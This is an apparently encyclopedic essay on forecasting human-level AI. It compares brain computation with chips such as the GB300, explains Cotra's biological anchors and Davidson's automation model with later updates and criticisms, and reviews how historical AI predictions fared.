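AI chips have far less memory relative to their speed than the brain does by Moravec's figures, which give it about one byte for each operation per second. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a page of benchmark results, lists the GB300 with 288 gigabytes of memory. That is one byte for roughly every 17,000 operations per second. By Moravec's figures, one GB300 is fifty times as fast as a brain, but about 350 of them would be needed to match its memory. A chip also has to fetch its parameters from memory, whereas a synapse stores its weight where the brain uses it.

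Epoch AI tried to include these limits in a new measure in November 2026. Li (2026), in *Inference Performance Index*, compared chips by memory and communication with each other as well as FLOP/s. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, explains that the index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. In the modelled workload, each agent has built up 262,000 tokens of context, and the chip keeps stored results for those tokens while it processes about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an older Nvidia chip, the H200.

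Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that the GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of the H100, a still older chip, although it performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. The H100 and H200 have the same peak speed, so the two comparisons together separate the effect of memory from that of arithmetic.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second, relative to H100 | Memory | Modelled capacity for agents, relative to H100 |
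|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 1 |
| H200 | 1 | 141 GB | about 3 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 288 GB | about 25 |

The H200 can serve about three times as many requests as the H100, although it does no more arithmetic per second. Its memory is faster and larger, and because the model's parameters take up a fixed amount, all the extra space is available for the agents' stored results. If a model occupies 60 GB of every chip it runs on, an H100 has 20 GB left for those results and an H200 has 81 GB, about four times as much.

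Connections between chips also affect capacity. According to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 in a linked group of 72 has about 1.9 times the modelled capacity of a B300, which has the same kind of processor but works in groups of eight.

These capacities are modelled, and the index does not account for how well the software uses the hardware. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. Even if the GB300's lead over the H100 were halved, it would still be about five times the lead expected from their difference in arithmetic speed.

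The distinction also affects estimates of how fast the world's computing power is growing. Li (2026), in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, found that across all AI chips sold, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Hardware parity

Hardware parity is the point at which a computer performs as many useful operations per second as a human brain is estimated to perform. Nvidia's V100, a single chip, passed Moravec's estimate of 10^14 at peak speed in 2017, and the H100 reached Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 in 2022. A GB300 running at 40 per cent of its peak, a realistic rate, would still perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second.

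None of these chips brought human-level AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work and found that none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*). Tasks from one research group are a narrow test, but they are the kind of office work that should suit a language model.

Matching the brain's computation is not enough to produce human-level AI, as McCarthy argued in 1976. This is consistent with the views of Moravec, who expected powerful hardware to make the necessary programs easier to find, and Carlsmith, who warned that creating the software might be very hard. The comparison also covers only the computation needed to run a system, not to train it. Training ResNet-152 took about a billion times as much computation as using it to classify one picture.

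The brain may need more than 10^15 operations per second, but a shortage of raw computing speed for running a system is now a poor explanation for the absence of human-level AI. A rack of 72 GB300s can perform about 3.6 × 10^17 operations per second, which is above the top of Carlsmith's main range, and five such racks would have the 100 terabytes of memory that Moravec thought necessary. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s. Together these chips could perform more than 10^21 operations per second, the level that Carlsmith thought the brain was unlikely to exceed. Linking them all into one fast machine would be much harder, but few of the estimates require one that large. Only the more detailed brain emulations would still need more operations per second than existing hardware can perform.

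Today's language models use less computation than the brain when they answer a single user. A model with 10^11 active parameters, writing 100 tokens a second, uses about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is a fiftieth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. It also has about a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. A supporter of scaling can fairly say that such a model doesn't show what a brain-sized one could do.

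If a model of that size did everything a person can do at a computer, it would prove that 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s is enough for that work, however much computation the brain uses. If the model failed, that would be much weaker evidence that more is needed, because a better program might still succeed on the same chip.

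## From brain estimates to arrival dates: the biological anchors model

To get from the brain's speed to a date for human-level AI, a forecaster needs to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford it. Cotra (2020) combined these estimates in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, written for Open Philanthropy, which had also published Carlsmith's study of the brain. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, called her model the forecast he found most informative in *Forecasting transformative AI*.

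Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" (TAI) to mean AI that makes the world economy grow at roughly 30 per cent a year instead of 3. Such a system might still fail at some things people can do, but later writers have mostly treated her dates for TAI as dates for human-level AI.

Cotra first asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with 2020 methods. She had no direct way to find out, so she made six guesses from biology, called anchors, and gave each a probability. She then projected how much computation developers could afford in each later year.

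### A lifetime, evolution and the genome

The simplest anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. Cotra assumed that people take about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach their full productivity, and that the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s throughout:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about twenty times the estimate for a human brain's first 32 years. It could not do everything a 32-year-old can, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of 2023.

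Cotra had expected this. She raised the figure about a thousandfold, mainly because neural networks need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on text that would take a person 3,000 years to read, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, had played for the equivalent of 400,000 years. She also ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, and gave less probability to amounts up to 10^27. AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million to train, and she thought that if a run of that size could transform the economy, some company would already have done it. These adjustments brought the median to 10^28 FLOP.

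The evolution anchor adds up the computation in every nervous system since the first animals with neurons, some 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra assumed that the typical animal over that time was something like a nematode, a tiny worm, with 10^21 of them alive at any moment and each performing 10^4 FLOP/s:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra's total for the computation performed over evolution works better as an upper bound than as an estimate of what engineers would need. Natural selection did not keep populations small or test cleanly for intelligence, so engineers should be able to use less computation. By Cotra's figures, AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than one second of evolution. However, her total covers only the animals' brains, and repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in.

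The genome anchor starts from the amount of information in human DNA, about 750 million bytes. Evolution produced the brain by adjusting that much information, so researchers might need only about 750 million parameters, even if the finished system did as much computation per second as a brain. Cotra's median for this anchor was 3 × 10^33 FLOP, but she doubted that anyone could design such a compact network soon. She calculated that, if the anchor were right, training a small model to learn new video games as quickly as people do would have cost about $2 million in 2020, yet nobody had managed it.

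### Neural networks and slow feedback

Cotra relied most on three anchors that combine the brain's speed with what researchers know about training neural networks. She allowed the system 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her figure for the brain, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. A network of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain. Her formula then has three factors:

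training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

"Lesson" here means what Cotra called an effective horizon. Epoch AI explains it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the system better or worse. The effect of a change is clear at once in a network that predicts the next word, but might take a year to become clear in one that manages a building project.

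Cotra illustrated the formula with a model that learns unfamiliar video games as fast as a person. She gave it 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per second of experience, and assumed that each lesson lasts an hour, since a person needs hours to get good at a new game. She estimated the number of lessons as 1,700 times the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8:

1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^10 lessons

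10^11 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds × 6.5 × 10^10 lessons ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

At 2020 prices this would have cost about $200 million. If one-second lessons had been enough, it would have cost about $60,000.

Cotra was most uncertain about the length of a lesson. She had reason to expect long lessons, because a transformative system would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that ability evolved through natural selection, where feedback comes about once a generation. But developers may be able to shorten lessons by rewarding behaviour that usually leads to good results, much as parents praise a child for brushing her teeth without waiting to see whether she gets cavities. Skills learned on short problems may also carry over to long ones. Cotra therefore used three ranges, with typical lessons of about half a minute, nine hours and a year.

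### Weights and dates

| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

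Cotra weighted the anchors by personal judgement. The economist David Roodman disliked the way she combined them and proposed requiring them to agree. Commenters on *Roodman’s Thoughts on Biological Anchors* replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses, so there is no reason to expect agreement. The commenters' logic seems right, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on the weights, and Cotra had little evidence for setting them.

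The three anchors that require the least computation together have 35 per cent of the weight, and so do the three possibilities at the high end. The median of the whole distribution is therefore close to the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so that much computation would have cost 3 × 10^17 dollars, thousands of times the world's annual output.

Cotra expected cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and better algorithms to close this gap. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, she assumed the amount of computation a dollar buys would double every two and a half years. For the short-horizon anchor, she assumed better algorithms would halve the computation required every three years, up to a total reduction of about a hundredfold. The model's probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of its distribution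 of computing requirements that developers could afford to meet by that year.

Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, gave the model's results in *Biological Anchors* (2022): a 10 per cent chance by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Cotra's own median was 2050, but she moved it to 2040 in August 2022, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

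### Davidson's feedback loops

In Cotra's projection, AI arrives at the end of the process. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a version in which AI gradually takes over work and speeds up its own development.

Davidson measured progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could profitably automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. He assumed that, with 2022 methods, automating all of them would take 10^36 FLOP and automating 20 per cent would take 10^32. He had little evidence for the size of this gap, but what he had included how AI systems improve as they grow and how animals' behaviour varies with brain size.

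Two feedback loops then speed up AI progress. When AI can automate about 6 per cent of tasks, investors realise how valuable it is and spend much more. AI also starts to do AI research. To show how strong the second loop could be, Davidson imagined a developer who spends four months and 10^32 FLOP training a system that can do a researcher's job. If each copy runs on 10^16 FLOP/s, a tenth of the training hardware could then run about 100 million copies. He supposed that doubling the efficiency of AI software would by then take 4 million years of human research. The copies would finish in two weeks if they could split the work perfectly, but Davidson estimated that they would take about a month.

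Research doesn't divide so neatly, because some experiments have to wait for others and for free chips. The model therefore lets tasks that AI cannot do hold back the rest. With Davidson's preferred settings, AI could automate 20 per cent of tasks by about 2036 and all of them by about 2040. (Alexander's retrospective of February 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives Davidson's median as 2043.)

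A few settings control so much of the model that evidence about the hardest tasks can, oddly, change its results for easier ones. Suppose new evidence suggests that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more computation than Davidson thought, but the requirement for automating 20 per cent of tasks is unchanged. The gap between the two requirements grows from 10^4 to 10^7. The model's code uses the same gap to space out the easier tasks, so the requirement for automating 5 per cent drops from about 1/27 of the 20 per cent level to about 1/300. As a result, investors in the model recognise AI's potential about two and a half years earlier.

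### The 2025 update and its growth figures

In a February 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, John Crox updated Davidson's model and moved the predicted date of full automation from about 2040 to about 2030. He made two changes, which had roughly equal effects.

Crox first replaced the growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. The key rate is the growth of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer has four times as much hardware as last year and needs only a third as much computation for the same result, effective compute has grown twelvefold. Using the measured rates, with no other changes, moved the model's date from 2040 to late 2034.

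Crox also lowered the amount of computation required. He assumed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks and took their effective compute to be about 10^27 FLOP. He then used Davidson's curve to estimate that full automation would take 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a five-thousandth of Davidson's 10^36. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. When Crox allowed for slowing trends and different starting assumptions, his scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

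Alexander's article uses slightly different growth figures. It splits Epoch AI's total of 10.7-fold a year into 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and 3.0-fold growth from better algorithms. It also gives 3.6 as the total growth that Cotra and Davidson had expected, which looks too high, at least for Davidson. Crox put Davidson's original total at about 2.5, and Davidson's settings multiply to about 2.4 before a small allowance for better hardware. Alexander and Crox nearly agree on the measured growth, since both use a factor of 3 for algorithms and differ only on physical compute.

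A simple calculation shows how much these rates matter. Training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Cotra's medium-horizon median is eleven orders of magnitude higher. The number of years needed to close that gap is 11 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Where the figure comes from | Years to grow by 10^11 | Starting from 2020 |
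|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Davidson's original model, according to Crox | 28 | 2048 |
| 3.6-fold | Expected growth, according to Alexander | 20 | 2040 |
| 10.7-fold | Measured growth, according to Alexander | 11 | 2031 |
| 12-fold | Measured growth, according to Crox | 10 | 2030 |

Constant growth is a simplification, since growth slows in both original models. In Davidson's, physical compute grows by only about 25 per cent a year after 2029. Still, the choice of anchor matters less when growth is faster. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes about eighteen years to cross at 2.5-fold annual growth but about seven at 10.7-fold. The blogger Nostalgebraist similarly complained that Cotra's elaborate model mostly expressed an assumption that Moore's law would continue. With enough years of steady exponential growth, developers could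 have enough compute even to repeat evolution.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs doesn't help estimate how much the other needs. In his view, averaging the six anchors would not help, because an average of numbers unrelated to the answer is also unrelated to it.

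Computer chess gives this objection some support. Better methods let Pocket Fritz 4 play at grandmaster strength while examining one ten-thousandth as many positions per second as Deep Blue. Nobody could have predicted that improvement from facts about Kasparov's brain.

The objection is weaker if the anchors are read only as upper limits. If evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, a similar search on a computer could presumably do so too, given enough computation and a rich enough simulated world. But an upper limit of 10^41 FLOP is too high to help much in choosing a date.

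Yudkowsky also doubted that progress in algorithms works like a steady multiplier. Alexander's 2022 article quotes a dialogue in which Yudkowsky tests the idea on the past. If researchers had become about fifty times better at turning computation into intelligence since the years before deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), then the old methods with fifty times the computation should match anything deep learning could do in 2021. Yudkowsky plainly thought they could not. Some new methods do things that the old ones could not do at any practical scale.

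Cotra had made some allowance for this. She distinguished steady improvements from breakthroughs that turn an impossible task into a feasible one, and she gave a 10 per cent chance that none of her anchors would be enough. But Yudkowsky expected breakthroughs to make AI arrive sooner. He reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find a better one before then.

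He later complained, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, that Open Philanthropy's timelines had seemed to centre on Cotra's estimate and that such badly reasoned beliefs had controlled funding. He considered a late date a practical mistake because it gave people a reason to put off work on AI's dangers.

### The dispute of 2026

Alexander argued that most of Cotra's model had held up. AI had improved mainly through bigger training runs, effective compute had proved a useful measure, and her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. The main failure was her forecast of algorithmic progress, which she had expected to be about 30 per cent a year but which turned out to be about 200 per cent.

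Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every sixteen months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because nobody could train directly for that goal. That assumption explains only some of the error, because even the study's rate is a gain of about 68 per cent a year, while a 200 per cent gain means halving every seven and a half months.

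The model also used a single value for this rate. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, pointed out that this made the forecast overconfident. If Cotra had used a wide range of possible rates, the same anchors would have given early dates a higher probability.

Alexander thought that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days, would hardly change the results. He added that AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds, so the short-horizon anchor was too low. This confuses the length of a task with the time a system waits for feedback in training, which is what Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis is about. The hypothesis allows for skills that carry over to much longer tasks. If anything, a model that trains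 mostly by predicting the next token and can then do an hour's work is evidence for it.

A reply on LessWrong rejected Alexander's defence, arguing that rough estimates work when each step is wrong by a factor of two or so, but not when the estimator has no idea how the thing works. It said that nematodes dominating the evolution anchor should have warned everyone that the method no longer addressed the question. It was not reassured that absurdly high and low guesses cancelled out, because the same process had produced the guesses in the middle. It concluded that Cotra's forecast was bad and Yudkowsky's much better.

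The two also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's breakthrough had come. From 2024, developers got large gains by letting models reason for longer before answering. Alexander thought this was too small a change to count as a new paradigm. The reply called it exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, and estimated that GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Cotra's model counts training compute, so it leaves out most of the compute developers now use to produce answers. Training compute may still be a useful guide, though, because longer reasoning works only with a model that has already learned a great deal.

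### Scoring a forecast before the event

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet check Cotra's date of 2052. Alexander and his critic both call the date wrong because most forecasters now expect transformative AI much sooner, but those forecasters could be mistaken. Alexander suspected in 2023 that people adjust such models until the results match the prevailing mood. If so, a new result of 2030 that "matches the current vibes", as he put it in 2026, is poor evidence that the model works.

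The growth rates are easier to judge because they describe years that have already passed. Cotra's figure for algorithms was much too low, and that will remain true even if human-level AI takes until 2060. But in Crox's calculation, that error doesn't explain the whole change in Davidson's date. Correcting the growth of both hardware and algorithms brought the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from cutting the required computation five-thousandfold, based on a guess about what AI could do in 2024. That guess isn't based on the brain, so the version of the model that gives 2030 largely no longer relies on biological anchors.

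This helps Yudkowsky's case against the anchors, but it doesn't show that he is a good forecaster. He offered few dates, and the best known is an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan on 2030, which Alexander described as not totally serious. A forecaster can also be right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did, but for the wrong reasons. Even AI's arrival might not settle whether the anchors were informative, because they cover so many orders of magnitude that the true requirement could easily fall within their range by luck.

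Larger training runs should provide some evidence about the anchors sooner. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest runs of late 2026 are equivalent to about 5 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is fifty times the median for the lifetime anchor, and Cotra counted it as evidence against an anchor when an affordable amount of computation had not produced transformative AI. At the same pace, developers will pass the short-horizon median a little over a year later and the medium-horizon median in about 2031. If they pass both without transformative AI, the anchors will have been too low, and the faster growth that made Cotra's date look too late will not have been enough to produce it.

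## Predicted dates for human-level AI and how they fared

People have been predicting the arrival of machine intelligence since 1950. Many of the dates they gave have already passed, though Cotra's and Davidson's have not. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018 and lists 19 surveys on the question, the first from 1972.

Some forecasters predicted when AI would gain an ability, such as passing for human in conversation, while others predicted when hardware would reach a milestone, such as a cheap computer as fast as the brain. A forecaster can be right about the hardware and wrong about the ability, or the reverse.

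### Turing's fifty years

Alan Turing made one of the first forecasts exact enough to check. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and must say which is which. Turing (1950) believed that in about fifty years, computers with storage for about 10^9 binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes.

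He thought the problem was "mainly one of programming". Parts of the machines of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, so he saw probably no need for faster computers at all. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and worked out that some sixty people could do the job in the time available:

60 people × 50 years × about 330 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 10^9 digits

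He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a simple program like a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments.

No program came close to Turing's threshold in 2000. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman nominally met it by fooling a third of the judges at an event in London, but it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and ignorance. A more convincing result came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute tests with a person and a language model side by side. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a persona.

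Turing was therefore about 25 years early. His child machine was a better guess than his date, since developers train today's models on data and then with rewards. He badly underestimated the speed needed, at least for the methods people have found. Even a small language model would be too slow to be useful on a 1 MIPS computer, and his own machines were much slower than that.

### Optimism in the 1950s and 1960s

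Luke Muehlhauser, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, tracked down many early forecasts and read them in context for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). He reports that excitement about human-level AI seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, though later writers have exaggerated some of the best-known forecasts.

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". People often date this line to 1965, when a book reprinted it. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face.

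Comparative advantage concerns who should do which job, and it can leave work for people even if machines could do all of it, because a firm with few machines would use them where they gain the most. Simon made this distinction himself by saying what machines could do "technologically" before turning to economics. This context makes his picture of society less extreme, but his technical claim still failed, because no machine of 1980 could do most human jobs. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, rates the essay much more highly as a description of how people and computers would divide up work.

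In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until about 1972 to 1989. Three years later he revised the date to 1978 and estimated a cost of between $50 million and $5 billion. He thought the hard part was matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine like a human baby to cost many times more, but getting from the baby to Newton to add only a small percentage to the cost.

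By 1965, Good claimed only that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would more probably than not be built in the twentieth century. In 1970 he put the date at 1994, give or take ten years, about fifteen years later than the central date he had given eleven years earlier. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good expected the first such machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry" and thought its designers would need to understand more about the brain or human thought. Researchers have since built vast neural networks, mostly as software, without much of that understanding.

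Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was wrong on any ordinary reading of "generation". Critics more often quote a 1970 *Life* article in which he supposedly promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. The article also gave Turing's first name as Ronald and wildly exaggerated what a research robot could do, so it is poor evidence of what Minsky thought.

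Some of their contemporaries were more careful. In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider wrote that people and computers might work in partnership for fifteen years before machines could do much of the thinking alone, but that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". In 1977 McCarthy gave human-level AI five to 500 years. Neither range has been proved wrong yet, but both were too wide to help anyone decide what to do.

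### Dates for hardware

By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had seen how hard the problem was, and few of them published predicted dates. The collection Muehlhauser examined has only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three projected the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's.

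Moravec's first target was 10^12 operations per second. He later recalled thinking in 1974 that a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings could reach it in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) predicted that enough power would be available "at great cost in a decade" and cheaply by the end of the century. The supercomputer ASCI Red first reached that speed at the end of 1996, and $200 graphics cards reached it in 2008, each about eight years later than he had predicted in 1978.

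In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec raised his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level AI to 10^13 calculations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. This time his hardware dates were too cautious. In 2003, Virginia Tech built a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers that passed 10^13 for about $6 million, and in 2020 Sony released the PlayStation 5, a $500 games console with a peak speed slightly above it.

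Moravec's 1998 target was 10^14 operations per second, which he expected cheap machines to reach in the 2020s. Whether they have depends on which operations are counted. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a $700 graphics card from 2020, can perform more than 2 × 10^14 operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers. Consumer cards didn't reach the target in 32-bit arithmetic until the RTX 5090 came out in 2025 at $2,000. Moravec himself counted computer instructions, and by that measure even the 64-core processor of 2020 reached only about a fortieth of the target.

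His forecast of speed was correct by the 8-bit measure, which suits neural networks. But the RTX 3080 has 10 gigabytes of memory, a ten-thousandth of what he thought the brain has.

Kurzweil followed similar trends, but his prediction was wrong because he used a higher estimate of the brain's computing speed. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by about 2020. Even a GB300, which costs far more than $1,000, reaches only about half that speed.

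| Forecast | Speed and price | Predicted date | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | 10^12, at great cost | About 1988 | 1996 |
| Moravec, 1978 | 10^12, inexpensive | By 2000 | 2008 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $10 million | Before 2010 | By 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $1,000 | By 2030 | 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 in a cheap machine | 2020s | 2020 for 8-bit arithmetic, 2025 for 32-bit |
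| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 for $1,000 | About 2020 | Not yet |

### Dates for abilities

Those graphics cards do not run human-level AI, but that doesn't refute Moravec's hardware forecast. In 1978 he treated the necessary programs as a separate question and called the time they would take "a matter of controversy".

He also predicted a date for the programs, based on a strange comparison with evolution. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, about as long again to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach people. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and, he thought, semi-intelligent machines by 1980. If thirty years of engineering corresponded to 300 million years of evolution, "truly smart machines" would arrive by 2010. The comparison gives no reason to expect the last step to take engineers the same thirty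 years as the earlier ones, and it took longer.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote in 1993 that technology would create greater than human intelligence within thirty years, largely because of the trend in hardware. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He kept the same range in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010).

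Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. His bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor specifies two-hour interviews, so passing a five-minute test doesn't settle it. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, said in 2011 that human-level AI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. He has said he based his forecast on the growth of both computing power and data.

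| Forecast | Ability and date | Main basis | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Imitation game, about 2000 | Programming | Reached about 25 years late |
| Simon, 1957 | World chess champion by 1967 | Methods | Reached in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | Any human work by 1980 | Methods | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | Far beyond any person by 2000, more probably than not | Brain theory and neural circuitry | Did not happen |
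| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Methods | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1978 | Truly smart machines by 2010 | Hardware and evolution | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level machines by 2028 | Hardware | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater than human intelligence, 2005 to 2030 | Hardware | Right about the start, end still open |
| Moravec, 1998 | All human abilities by about 2048 | Hardware | Open |
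| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | Turing test by 2029 | Hardware and brain research | Open |
| Legg, 2011 | Even odds of human-level AI by 2028 | Computing power and data | Open |

The forecasts based on methods have done worse in this table, but they are older and had shorter deadlines. Moravec's forecast of 2010 is the only hardware-based one whose deadline has fully passed.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

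Predictions from a few famous people are a poor sample. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions that two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range.

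The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years or more, but 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert and 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI, and that current forecasts probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones.

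The comparison with failed forecasts is weaker than it looks. A forecast made in 1970 could fail by 2012 only if it predicted human-level AI in less than 42 years, so the failed forecasts would have short timelines whatever forecasters as a whole believed.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", as opposed to a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good, Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong re-sorted the forecasters by occupation.

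| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working towards AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Every group except the last still favors dates 10 to 25 years ahead, but this preference is about twice as common among people who work on AGI as among other AI researchers. That may be partly because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. The groups are also small. AI Impacts, Grace's research project, later cleaned up the data, and its version includes only 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers who made predictions after 2000.

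For that version, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes removing duplicates, survey results and statements about something else, which cut the 95 predictions to 65. The page also describes a problem with using midpoints. "In about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean nearly the same thing, but the midpoint method can put them fifty years apart.

Both analyses contradict the popular theory that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. In Armstrong and Sotala's data, only 12 of 55 forecasters chose a date within five years of their expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how many years away they predicted AI to be.

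### Who gets into the record

Muehlhauser worried more about how the forecasts were collected. Of the 65 forecasts, 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and a series of interviews by one blogger in 2011 and 2012. The people searching for forecasts belonged to a similar social circle, and other people might have found different forecasts.

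People who volunteer a date in public also tend to predict earlier dates than people who answer surveys. AI Impacts compared the two among similar groups and found a gap of roughly a decade. Researchers who expect no dramatic progress for, say, sixty years have little reason to publish a prediction.

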